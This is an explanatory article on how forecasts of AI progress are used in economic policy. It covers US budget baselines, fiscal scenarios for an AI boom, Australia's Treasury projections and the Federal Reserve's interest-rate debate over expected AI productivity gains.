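# Forecasts of AI Progress as a Basis for Economic Policy, and How Reliable They Have Been

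## How a prediction about AI becomes a reason for an economic policy

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do with their minds, such as writing, programming, reading images and proving theorems. A forecast of AI progress predicts what this software will be able to do and when. Researchers have made such forecasts since the field began in the 1950s, and economic officials began to use them in the 2020s. A finance ministry that expects AI to speed up growth also expects more tax revenue. A central bank that expects the same growth has to consider how it affects interest rates. A labour ministry that expects mass layoffs may want a new benefit in place before they begin.

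Officials regularly write budgets, set pension obligations and revise tax codes, and AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) treats each such decision as a bet on one economic future, whether or not they intend it. Even leaving AI out of the projections amounts to forecasting that it will have no effect. A government that borrows against an AI boom that never comes risks a debt crisis and inflation. If the boom does come and the government had planned for ordinary growth, it may face mass job losses with an unemployment system designed for small ones. Published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%, so some plans will turn out badly wrong.

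### Four steps from forecast to policy

An argument that leads from a prediction about AI to an economic policy has four steps:

1. Capability: what AI systems will be able to do by a given date.
2. Adoption: how fast firms, households and public services put those systems to use.
3. Economic effect: what that use does to output, jobs and prices.
4. Policy: what the government should therefore do.

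In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) observe that public debate often conflates questions about AI capability, economic outcomes and policy. They separate the three and treat adoption as part of the economic question. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat adoption as a separate stage in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Separating the stages is useful because computer scientists mostly predict when a capability will exist, while economists mostly predict when the economy will change. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

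Suppose a health ministry hears that AI will soon read medical scans better than doctors do, and decides to pay for retraining radiologists, the doctors who specialise in reading them. The capability forecast looks fairly sound, since AI already reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, according to AI Frontiers. It could still fail, because a program that does well on a laboratory's test images may do worse on images from another hospital's machines.

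Adoption can still fail. A hospital that wants to use the program needs approval under medical-device rules, an insurer willing to pay for the reading, and some clarity about who is liable when the program misses a tumour.

If hospitals overcome all of those obstacles and each radiologist gets through twice as many scans, the ministry expects half the jobs to go. But scans will also be cheaper and quicker, and if doctors respond by ordering three times as many, the country will need 50% more radiologists than before. Employment will have risen when the ministry expected it to fall, even though adoption went exactly as predicted.

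Or suppose a third of the jobs do disappear over ten years. The retraining scheme may still waste money, because retirements could account for most of such a slow decline. The ministry would then have done better to train fewer new radiologists. Even a correct forecast of the economic effect doesn't settle which policy to choose. Sarma and colleagues describe a forecast as one input alongside goals, constraints and tolerance for risk, so two officials who accept the same forecast can reasonably choose different policies.

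Each step needs its own probability, conditional on the step before it. Some invented numbers make the point. A planner gives an 80% chance to a capability arriving by 2030, 50% to wide adoption by 2035 if it does arrive, and 50% to a large rise in output if adoption is wide. The chance that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. The planner started with something near a safe bet and ended with a long shot, without doubting the AI researchers at any point. (This covers only one path. Output might also rise a good deal through weaker, cheaper AI in wide use, so 20% is not the probability of an AI boom as such.)

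History gives only loose guidance on how long the gaps between steps last. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first use of electric power, according to research that Sarma and colleagues review. They contrast this with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in 2022. The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because signing up for a chatbot takes a minute, whereas factory owners had to rebuild their plants to get the full benefit of electric motors. AI could follow either pattern, depending on whether firms can fit it into existing work or must reorganise first. It might also shorten the wait by doing some of the reorganising itself, as no earlier technology could, for example by handling the paperwork for regulatory approval.

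### What AI can do in December 2026

AI now does some things that no human had managed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes him as saying he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. A day later Lean's own community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026). In software, AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) finish jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks this with the 50% time horizon, a measure proposed in *Measuring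 AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). It is the length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2026 *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for a leading model, with a wide error range of 5 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks to test on. By November the horizon was about a working week, as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported. AI still makes elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test published on 24 November, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer a question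 and three close variants correctly, four times each, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

This does not mean AI is worse than people at simple work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, so the test overstates how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. People made mistakes too. Individual participants answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, and nobody tested whether people stay right across sixteen attempts. The pattern of the models' errors is more informative than the total. A model that was right 97% of the time and erred at random would get sixteen answers right in a row only 61% of the time (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. That is good news for adoption, because a firm can find the tasks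 that models get wrong and keep people on them.

Work that calls for judgement is a larger obstacle. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's November results, which included a task in which models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong, at the research group Epoch AI, tried six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The time horizon is also the task length at which a model fails half the time, and few firms would hand over a week's work at that failure rate unless they could easily check the result.

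Most long-range forecasts of capability have a more distant target, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sarma and colleagues use the term for AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is the most useful sense for economic policy. Some surveys of AI researchers ask instead about a harder standard, high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition concerns the third step, because even a very capable system would not qualify until society had changed. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach one of these levels, usually given as a range of dates with probabilities. Two timelines with the same date can predict very different things, and officials who miss this will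 misunderstand each other. In 2024 war-gaming exercises cited by Sarma and colleagues, participants recommended dramatically different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

### Measuring the economic effect

Economists mostly describe the effect on output in terms of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when workers have more equipment, and it also rises when the same labour and equipment yield more than before. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. The standard formula is:

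growth of labour productivity = growth of TFP + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour worked)

Capital's share is roughly one third, so if capital per hour grows 3% a year, it contributes 1 percentage point to labour productivity growth. If labour productivity grows 2%, the other point is TFP growth. The distinction matters for AI because companies are investing heavily in data centres, and this investment can raise labour productivity through the capital term before AI has changed how anyone else works.

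It also means that forecasts with similar figures may be predicting different things. In the standard model, higher TFP draws in further investment, so half a percentage point of extra TFP growth leads in the long run to about three quarters of a point of extra labour productivity growth (0.5 divided by two thirds). When one economist forecasts TFP and another forecasts labour productivity, part of the gap between their figures comes from the difference in measures.

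### Where the forecasts come from

Company leaders state their expectations in interviews and essays, rarely in a form that can be scored later, and they have products to sell. In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for precisely worded events, and the organisers score them once the outcome is known. People with a measured record of unusual accuracy are called superforecasters. Expert surveys collect dates or probabilities from AI researchers, and sometimes from economists. A trend line extends a measured quantity, such as METR's time horizon, by assuming it will keep growing at its past rate. Growth models use equations to turn an assumption about AI, such as the share of tasks it can take over, into a path for output and wages.

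Some of these forecasts are conditional, meaning they predict what will happen if something else happens first. Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and told participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely it was used. AI counted as having an ability only if it could use it as cheaply and reliably as people do. A participant could therefore expect rapid AI progress and little growth without contradiction, and a reader can tell whether the participant doubts the progress or its effect on growth.

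One test of any forecaster is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should occur. Checking this takes many questions whose outcomes are known. The first arrival of AGI would be a single event, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters can build a record on shorter-term questions, such as next year's scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks for comparing AI systems), but it is uncertain whether skill at those carries over to events decades away.

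### Four uses of a forecast

Budget offices can build a forecast about AI into their baseline projections, which are their central forecasts of the economy and public finances under current law. A baseline must assume a rate of productivity growth, and the US Congressional Budget Office now makes an allowance for AI in its own. Small errors in that rate compound over time. An economy that grows 2% a year instead of 1.5% is about 5% larger after ten years, and its tax receipts are larger by roughly the same proportion. If AI caused mass layoffs, the legislature would probably respond, but the baseline leaves out that response because it assumes current law stays in place.

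Each interest-rate decision a central bank makes depends on how it expects the economy to develop and on its estimate of the neutral interest rate, which neither stimulates nor slows the economy. The timing of a predicted productivity boom therefore matters as much as its size. If the boom comes five years late, a thirty-year projection may be only modestly wrong, but a bank that cut rates in anticipation may already have let inflation rise.

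Ministers and company leaders also cite forecasts to support spending plans, such as subsidies for data centres, a retraining fund or a basic income. It matters whether the plan would change if the forecast did. Some plans have other justifications and would still be justified if AI progressed much more slowly, but a plan funded by tax revenue from AGI would not.

A government can also treat a forecast as a risk to insure against, which can justify a policy even if the event is unlikely. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to plan for AGI in the same way. Suppose there is a 5% chance of job losses that would cost a country $400 billion without a plan and $200 billion with one. The plan would save an average of $10 billion (5% of $200 billion), so a government could justify spending up to that much on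 it, or more if it puts extra weight on avoiding disasters. A 5% chance would barely change a baseline projection, but it can give even an official who thinks the job losses probably won't happen a reason to vote for the plan.

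## Budget forecasts that count on AI growth

The nonpartisan US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) starts its baseline projections for Congress with potential GDP, the most that the economy can sustainably produce. CBO (2025) estimates this from the labour force, the capital stock and total factor productivity (TFP).

Higher output means higher incomes, which the government taxes. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) puts federal revenue at $8.3 trillion in 2036, with about half coming from individual income taxes, a third from payroll taxes on wages, and 7% from corporate income taxes. An AI boom that raises wages would therefore probably improve the budget more than one that raises company profits.

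*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) details four ways that faster growth affects federal debt. Revenue rises slightly faster than incomes, because people move into higher tax brackets. Spending also rises, but by less than GDP. Existing debt stays the same in dollars, so it shrinks relative to the economy. But faster growth also tends to raise interest rates, so the government pays more interest on new borrowing and when it refinances old debt.

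### The 0.1 point in the American baseline

CBO's first report on AI, published in December 2024, was a qualitative analysis, according to the House Budget Committee. CBO's February 2026 baseline was the first to include a productivity adjustment for AI, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

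The adjustment is 0.1 percentage point a year. Over ten years that compounds to 1.001 to the tenth power, or 1.01, so output in 2036 is about 1% higher than it would be without AI. Bove (2026), in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, reports the same 1% from CBO. (The sum hides a step. The 0.1 point applies to TFP in the nonfarm business sector, which is about three quarters of the economy, so the direct effect on GDP growth is nearer 0.075. Extra investment makes up the rest. Dynan and colleagues find that half a point of extra TFP growth leads to about 5% more GDP after a decade, which scales down to the same 1%.)

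CBO projects that GDP will reach about $47 trillion in 2036, so AI accounts for roughly $470 billion of that. With federal revenue at 17.8% of GDP, the government would collect about $83 billion of the AI output. The projected deficit that year is $3.1 trillion, or 6.7% of GDP. CBO projects that deficits will total $24.4 trillion from 2027 to 2036 and that debt will rise from 101% of GDP to 120%.

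Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy* quotes CBO's explanation for the 0.1 figure. The agency expects firms to become more efficient gradually as they adopt the generative AI applications "currently in production", because firms take years to fit such technology into their work. CBO says the figure could be wrong because AI might speed up the invention of new products and tasks, or might only keep innovation going at the pace of the past two decades.

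This reasoning explains why the figure is small, though it would fit 0.2 about as well as 0.1. The reasoning is also mostly a forecast of adoption. CBO finalised its economic projections on 3 December 2025 and attributed the gain to the spread of software that existed then. The models that complete a week's work in half of their attempts came later. The stated case for 0.1 doesn't depend on better models arriving, though they may change little if adoption is the bottleneck. Dynan and colleagues still used the same figure in July 2026, and they note that CBO has published no estimate of AI's effect after the first decade.

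### What an error would cost

A lasting change of 0.1 percentage point in productivity growth would change the ten-year deficit by about $300 billion, according to a CBO sensitivity analysis cited by CSIS. That is a little over 1% of the projected $24.4 trillion. If the AI gain never came, debt in 2036 would be about 122% of GDP instead of 120%, because the economy would be smaller and the debt larger. Other ordinary economic setbacks would add similar amounts to deficits. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) describes four scenarios with economic conditions worse than the baseline, and each adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits over the decade.

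The AI allowance is too small to do much damage by itself. CSIS is more worried about the recent jump in American labour productivity growth, from about 1.3% a year between 2013 and 2019 to 2.4% a year since 2022, most of which it attributes to firms shedding surplus staff. CSIS estimates that borrowing over ten years would rise by $1.1 trillion if half of that labour-driven gain reversed, and by $2.2 trillion if all of it did. At $300 billion per 0.1 point, the larger figure corresponds to a shortfall of about 0.7 point a year.

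That would be a forecasting error only for someone who had counted on the recent pace continuing, and CBO appears to have assumed slower growth. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects GDP growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. With the population growing 0.3% a year, output per person grows about 1.5% a year, and output per worker grows somewhat faster because a falling share of people work. Both rates are well below 2.4%. The $2.2 trillion is therefore better read as what it could cost if politicians counted on the recent pace than as a shortfall in CBO's baseline.

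The White House has come closer to counting on AI growth. It expects the economy to grow 3.0% a year, according to the AEI, a conservative think tank. After ten years, an economy growing at that rate is about 12% larger than one growing at 1.8%. By CBO's rule of thumb, the faster growth would reduce deficits by very roughly $3.6 trillion if it all came from productivity. The Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) finds that AI appears to be a significant part of the administration's calculation. Together with tariffs and lower interest rates, AI allows the White House to project that the deficit will halve over ten years.

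### AI gains against tariffs and lost workers

CBO's growth forecast combines gains from AI with losses from immigration and tariff policies. In CBO (2026), the short-term outlook published in January, the adoption of generative AI supports growth in 2027 and 2028 while lower immigration slows the growth of the labour force. By February the agency had cut its projection of the working-age population in 2035 by 2.4 million, and Bove quotes the agency calling AI an "offsetting factor". Tariffs also reduce output by raising the cost of imports and discouraging investment. In the near term, they lower productivity as workers and capital move into making things the country used to buy more cheaply abroad. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) estimates that foreign exporters have absorbed only about 5% of the cost of the tariffs.

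In the budget the sums look different:

| Change | Approximate effect on ten-year deficits |
|---|---|
| 2025 tax and spending act | +$4.7 trillion |
| Higher tariffs | −$3.0 trillion |
| Administrative actions on immigration | +$0.5 trillion |
| AI allowance of 0.1 point a year | −$0.3 trillion |

The first three figures are CBO's for 2026 to 2035, and the last applies the rule of thumb that CSIS cites. Tariffs lower output but still reduce the deficit because they raise so much revenue, provided the courts leave them in place. Immigration is the clearer case of an effect on the deficit that AI growth might offset, but AI's contribution is too small to cover it. One reason is that software, as Bove points out, does not pay taxes, unlike workers.

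Fewer immigrant workers will cost the government about half a trillion dollars whether or not AI makes the remaining workers more productive. CSIS is therefore not quite right to argue that the trade and immigration policies will turn out far more expensive than advertised if the AI gains fail to appear. A disappointing AI boom would change the budget total and make that cost harder to ignore. While growth stays near 1.8%, Congress can conclude from the forecast that the restrictions did no harm, even though the economy would have grown faster without them.

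### A boom large enough to matter

The Brookings Institution working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) models the federal budget over ten years under four scenarios in which AI does far more than CBO assumes. In the first, AI brings a broad productivity boom of the traditional kind. In the second it disrupts the labour market, in the third it improves health, and the fourth combines all three.

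In the favourable case, a productivity boom of a size seen once in a generation, the annual deficit falls from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. Harris and colleagues also describe this as a cut of about 5 percentage points by 2036, which fits if the starting point is CBO's 6.7% for that year. Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, put the gain in dollars. Since 4.7% of 2036 GDP is $2.2 trillion, that figure looks like the improvement in a single year's deficit, despite the headline. (It has nothing to do with the $2.2 trillion from CSIS, which is a ten-year total for an error in the other direction.)

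As a rough calculation, suppose federal spending in 2036 stays at the dollar amount CBO projects and revenue keeps its share of GDP. The economy would then have to be about 23% larger than in the baseline for the deficit to fall to 2% of GDP, which takes around 2 percentage points of extra growth every year. Less borrowing along the way would save interest and lower that requirement, but the boom would still have to be many times larger than CBO's allowance.

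Harris and colleagues then subtract five costs that could come with AI in particular:

- Longer lives. If AI leads to better medicine, more people reach old age and draw Social Security pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65.
- Displaced workers. People who leave the labour force because of AI may enrol in income-support programmes.
- Lower taxes on capital. The government taxes wages more heavily than profits and dividends, so average tax rates fall if income moves from workers to owners.
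- Higher interest rates. With debt at 120% of GDP, each extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost 1.2% of GDP a year.
- Defence. An arms race in AI could push up military spending.

Together these could offset more than half of the gain. The deficit in 2036 would then still be above 4% of GDP, higher than its 50-year average of 3.8%. That would be a large improvement on 6.7% and would slow the growth of the debt, but Congress would have to make up the rest by raising taxes or cutting spending. Economists who spoke to Reuters for *What AI windfall?* (2026) took a similar view of rich countries generally, saying that an AI boom might give governments more time to deal with their budget problems without solving most of them.

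The five costs are not equally likely. Higher interest rates would probably accompany any productivity boom, whatever caused it. Longer lives within ten years would require medical advances to pass through trials and reach patients quickly, and the arms race depends on decisions in several capitals. (Longer lives are also a cost only in the accounts. No one would turn down a cure to protect Medicare.)

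The effect on tax revenue could even be the opposite. In one scenario that Dynan and colleagues examine, all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of households. The debt falls by more than it does when everyone gains in proportion, because these households pay 25.9% of their income in federal tax, compared with an average of 20.6%. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Dynan and colleagues hold the split between wages and profits constant in this scenario, while Harris and colleagues shift income from wages to profits. A boom therefore helps the budget if it makes highly paid employees richer, but may not if it replaces them with machines.

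### Would Congress leave the savings alone?

CBO's extended projections put debt at 175% of GDP in 2056. Dynan and colleagues estimate that debt would be lower by 39% of GDP in the scenario where everyone gains in proportion, which adds half a percentage point a year to TFP growth for thirty years. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) reported a similar result from an earlier CBO exercise, in which debt in 2055 was 113% of GDP instead of 156%.

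Of the 39 points of this improvement, 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, and only 2 come from revenue rising faster than GDP. Social Security, for example, ties a new retiree's pension to wages but afterwards raises it only with prices, so in a boom older pensioners fall behind people still at work. Spending on defence, transport and scientific research also shrinks relative to GDP under the projection method. Dynan and colleagues expect spending of this kind, which Congress sets each year, to fall from 6.1% of GDP to 4.5% by 2056.

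Congress has rarely let that happen. Federal revenue and the main categories of spending other than Social Security and the major health programmes have held roughly steady as shares of GDP for decades. Dynan and colleagues therefore warn that the improvement could be "at least partly illusory". Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that the budget improves if no one acts on the disruption AI causes, but that he neither expects nor recommends such inaction. Economists at Deutsche Bank said of CBO's earlier scenarios that faster growth might simply encourage politicians to hand out more money, according to The Spokesman-Review.

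Higher health care spending could offset a good part of the gain even if Congress did nothing. A richer country spends more on doctors and hospitals, and the government pays for much of it. CBO assumes that in the long run, Medicare spending per person grows at the same rate as GDP per person plus an additional amount. But its alternative scenarios don't adjust Medicare spending for the first ten years, so a ten-year estimate can miss most of the response. Faster growth in health costs would also raise older people's premiums, and Congress has tended to increase subsidies when insurance costs rise.

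This pressure exists even without a boom. CBO told senators in May that rising costs per patient, after inflation, would add 41% to Medicare spending between 2026 and 2036. Still, health care would not consume all the budget gains from a boom. The 39-point estimate already includes faster growth in health spending after the first decade, and debt still falls. The argument that spending would absorb the gains becomes much stronger if Congress also adds subsidies and lets the rest of the budget grow with GDP.

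### Australia's hidden dependence on AI

Australia's Treasury has given AI a more prominent place than CBO has. Its *Intergenerational Report 2026* (2026), a 40-year projection published on 21 September, calls AI a "defining influence" on the economy and makes it the subject of the first chapter. The projections themselves are ordinary, with growth averaging 2% a year, down from 3% over the previous 40 years, mainly because the population ages and grows more slowly. Income per person is 55% higher by 2065–66, a rise of about 1.1% a year. The deficit narrows to 0.3% of GDP in 2036–37 and then widens to 1.8%.

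Critics drew opposite conclusions. Switzer (2026), in *2065*, accused the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, of basing 40 years of budget calculations on AI. The New Daily's *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (2026) objected that the promised benefits would only roughly maintain the status quo, which seems little for a technology that is supposed to transform society.

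Both can be right. For its long-run projections the Treasury uses productivity growth of 1.2% a year, and officials told a Senate hearing that the 2026 budget had at best firmed up their confidence in that existing figure, as Shepparton News reported. But productivity has been weak in recent years, and the Treasury describes AI as the first credible thing to speed it up in almost two decades, in words that Switzer quotes. AI then supplies a reason to believe in 1.2%, with nothing added on top. (Michael West Media's *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* reported that a Treasury brief expected gains of 1.2% a year from AI by 2030. As this equals the assumption for all productivity growth, it is probably the total and not AI's share.)

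CBO's AI forecast is easier to check than the Australian Treasury's, because a reader can subtract CBO's 0.1 percentage point for AI and see how the budget projections change. Checking the Treasury's forecast requires guessing what productivity growth would be without AI, and it may be well below the assumed 1.2%. A budget can therefore depend heavily on an AI forecast even if it has no separate line for it.

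### Prudence and the tails

Budget forecasters have good reasons to include only a small amount of growth from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity still appeared small. A forecast that is too low is also easier to correct than one that is too high, because a government can cut taxes or spend more later much more easily than it can withdraw a benefit that people have come to rely on.

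A central estimate can be reasonable and still give a poor idea of what to expect. CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, but the average matters more for expected deficits. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 70% chance of adding 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, a 20% chance of adding 0.5 and a 10% chance of adding 1.5. The middle outcome is 0.1, but the average is 0.32. Elmendorf told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a bigger boost than CBO does, but added, "I don't think anybody can know".

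CBO estimates about a two-thirds chance that growth in GDP, before adjusting for inflation, will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. Growth at the top of that range would produce an economy almost a third larger, in dollar terms, than growth at the bottom. But the range covers every source of error, including inflation, so a reader can't tell how much of it comes from uncertainty about AI.

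A wider range of growth forecasts would still leave out things a government needs to know, such as how many people lose their jobs. In the most extreme scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, TFP grows 1 percentage point faster each year, unemployment ends up 2 points higher, the share of adults in the labour force falls by 4 points, and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. They decline to assign it a probability. Two of their milder scenarios share the same growth and roughly the same path for the debt, but in one no one loses a job to AI, and in the other about 3 million Americans are out of work because of it at any given time.

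## Interest rates and the expected AI productivity boom

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, aims for inflation of 2% and as much employment as that allows. Its main tool is a short-term interest rate, which a committee with twelve voting members sets eight times a year. In 2026 the committee had to decide whether expected productivity gains from AI justified keeping the rate low, even though few of its members could yet find those gains in the economy.

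Before he became the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh argued that AI would slow the rise in prices and so leave the Fed room to lower interest rates. In a Wall Street Journal op-ed in November 2025, he predicted that AI would be a "significant disinflationary force" (quoted in Axios, *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*, 2026). In December he told an interviewer that AI was "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes", according to GlobeSt (2026).

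### More supply, slower inflation

Prices rise when spending grows faster than the economy's capacity to produce. If AI lets firms produce more with the same workers and equipment, and spending grows no faster than it would have otherwise, firms raise prices less.

If wages rise 4% a year and labour productivity grows 1.5%, as it did in the 2010s, the labour cost of each unit of output rises about 2.5% a year. If productivity grows 2.4%, the rate Axios gives for the past three years, that cost rises only about 1.6%. Workers get the same raise, and firms have less reason to increase prices, provided firms don't keep the savings as profit.

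But inflation was 3.7% in the figures Warsh had in August 2026, 1.7 points above the target. To close that gap through costs alone, annual productivity growth would have to rise by about 1.7 points while wages and spending carried on as before. CBO's budget baseline assumes AI will add 0.1 point, which would barely lower inflation, so Warsh's argument depended on a far larger boom arriving soon.

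Warsh's precedent was Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006. In the mid-1990s the economy was growing fast, and other officials wanted higher rates to prevent inflation. Greenspan resisted because he believed companies were becoming more productive than the official data showed, and he turned out to be right. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) describes Warsh's case as much the same.

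Greenspan judged that firms were already producing more and that the statistics were late, whereas Warsh in 2025 was predicting an AI productivity boom. This time the statistics improved first, before most companies had adopted AI. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, told Axios that companies say they haven't seen the productivity yet. Greenspan was also arguing against rate increases when inflation was low and a mistake would have been fairly easy to repair, but Warsh took over after more than five years of inflation above the target.

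Warsh does have a good point about evidence. He observed in his August speech at the Fed's annual gathering in Jackson Hole, *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026), that officials see only economic activity and "can only infer" what is happening to supply. Assuming that supply has not changed is therefore also a guess. A central bank that waits for proof of a boom will keep rates too high for a while, and some people will lose their jobs as a result.

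### Spending the gains in advance

Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, replied in May 2026 that the right response to a productivity boom depends on whether people expect it. If they do, they spend some of the expected income before they earn it. "The bigger the hype, the more rates would need to rise," he said in remarks reported by Kitco (2026).

Suppose, for example, that an economy produces 100 now and 100 later. People can borrow and lend at a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of zero, and they always spend half of the present value of their total income now and the rest later. So they spend 100 in each period, and prices are steady.

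Then they learn that AI will raise later output to 110. Their total income over the two periods is then 210, so they want to spend 105 today. The economy still produces only 100, and the extra 5 of demand pushes up prices. The central bank can prevent this by raising the interest rate, r, until people want to spend only 100 today. Spending today is ½ × (100 + 110/(1 + r)), which equals 100 when r is 10%. If the two periods are ten years apart, that is just under 1% a year.

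The answer changes if the gain has already arrived:

| Situation | Output now | Output people expect later | Spending they want now at a zero rate | Real rate that balances supply and demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Gain has arrived, and people expect it to last | 110 | 110 | 110 | 0% |
| Gain has arrived, but people expect it to fade | 110 | 100 | 105 | −9% |
| Gain is still to come, and people count on it | 100 | 110 | 105 | +10% |

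A productivity gain justifies a rate cut only when it has already arrived and people underestimate it. If it has arrived and people expect it to last, the central bank can hold rates steady even though growth is strong, which is close to what Greenspan did in the mid-1990s. By the time Greenspan's Fed began raising rates in 1999, the boom was widely known, share prices had soared and companies were investing on the assumption that it would continue.

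According to Axios, business leaders and investors take an AI boom for granted even more than their predecessors did with the internet boom. That puts 2026 closer to the bottom row of the table. The Chicago Fed makes the same distinction in a fuller model, where wages and prices adjust slowly. In the version where the boom is a surprise, total factor productivity grows 1 percentage point a year faster than normal, but people keep expecting growth to be normal in the next period.

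The example leaves out imports, which can supply some of the missing 5 and ease the pressure on prices at home. It also leaves out that many households can't borrow against a raise they may get in ten years, although shareholders hardly need to, because share prices rise as soon as investors expect the profits. And people who think AI will take their jobs may save more. If enough of them did, expectations of AI would lower demand today, but that doesn't seem to have been the main effect so far. In August Warsh reported that consumer spending had grown more than 2% in a year after inflation, and business investment in equipment and intangible assets such as software about 9%. He attributed more than half of this year's growth in business investment to AI.

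(Goolsbee had raised the danger of overheating as early as 2025, at a Stanford economics conference. He also said there of inflation, "I think we slayed that dragon", according to SIEPR, the Stanford institute that held it. Forecasting is hard for Warsh's critics too.)

### Higher growth and the neutral rate

Even if the boom arrives on time, it may not justify low rates for long, because faster growth can raise the neutral interest rate. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, gave one reason in November: if productivity grows permanently faster, firms find more projects worth investing in and compete for the money to fund them. In his view, rates could therefore rise over time even if inflation fell (Rugaber 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*).

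Warsh's prediction about inflation could thus come true without supporting his conclusion about interest rates. Suppose the neutral rate is 3%, with 2% inflation and a real rate of 1%. AI then raises growth by one percentage point, and the real neutral rate rises by the same amount, as it roughly does in the two-period example. The neutral rate is now 4%, so a central bank that keeps its rate at 3% is stimulating the economy.

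It is unclear how closely the neutral rate follows growth in practice. If it moved one for one, CBO's 0.1 point of added growth would raise the neutral rate by less than half the usual quarter-point step, and the Fed could ignore the change. The objection, like Warsh's argument, matters only if the boom is large.

The two effects can also follow one another. A central bank might keep rates low for a few years while gains arrive faster than people expect, then need higher rates than before once people notice the gains. To time this correctly, the bank would have to forecast both when the gains will come and when the public will notice them.

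### Data centres before productivity

Several Fed officials made the simpler objection in 2026 that companies have to build data centres before AI can raise output, and that the building raises prices in the meantime. Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, said in May that companies had announced about $1.5 trillion of data-centre investment. She saw signs that AI demand was pushing up the prices of chips, equipment, software, construction labour, electricity and water. Michael Barr, another governor, had warned earlier in the year that the boom could be inflationary in the near term, according to InvestmentNews' *For Kevin Warsh, all-powerful AI equals 'American Ingenuity'*.

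Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, calls himself an AI optimist. But in the bank's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, he found the evidence for a lasting rise in productivity growth "inconclusive". He called the demand pressures "real" and counted among them the spending of people whose AI shares had made them richer. He said it would be risky to rely on future productivity to solve today's inflation problem.

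Later price data were consistent with the warning. Rugaber reports that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record, and that several policymakers blamed demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper.

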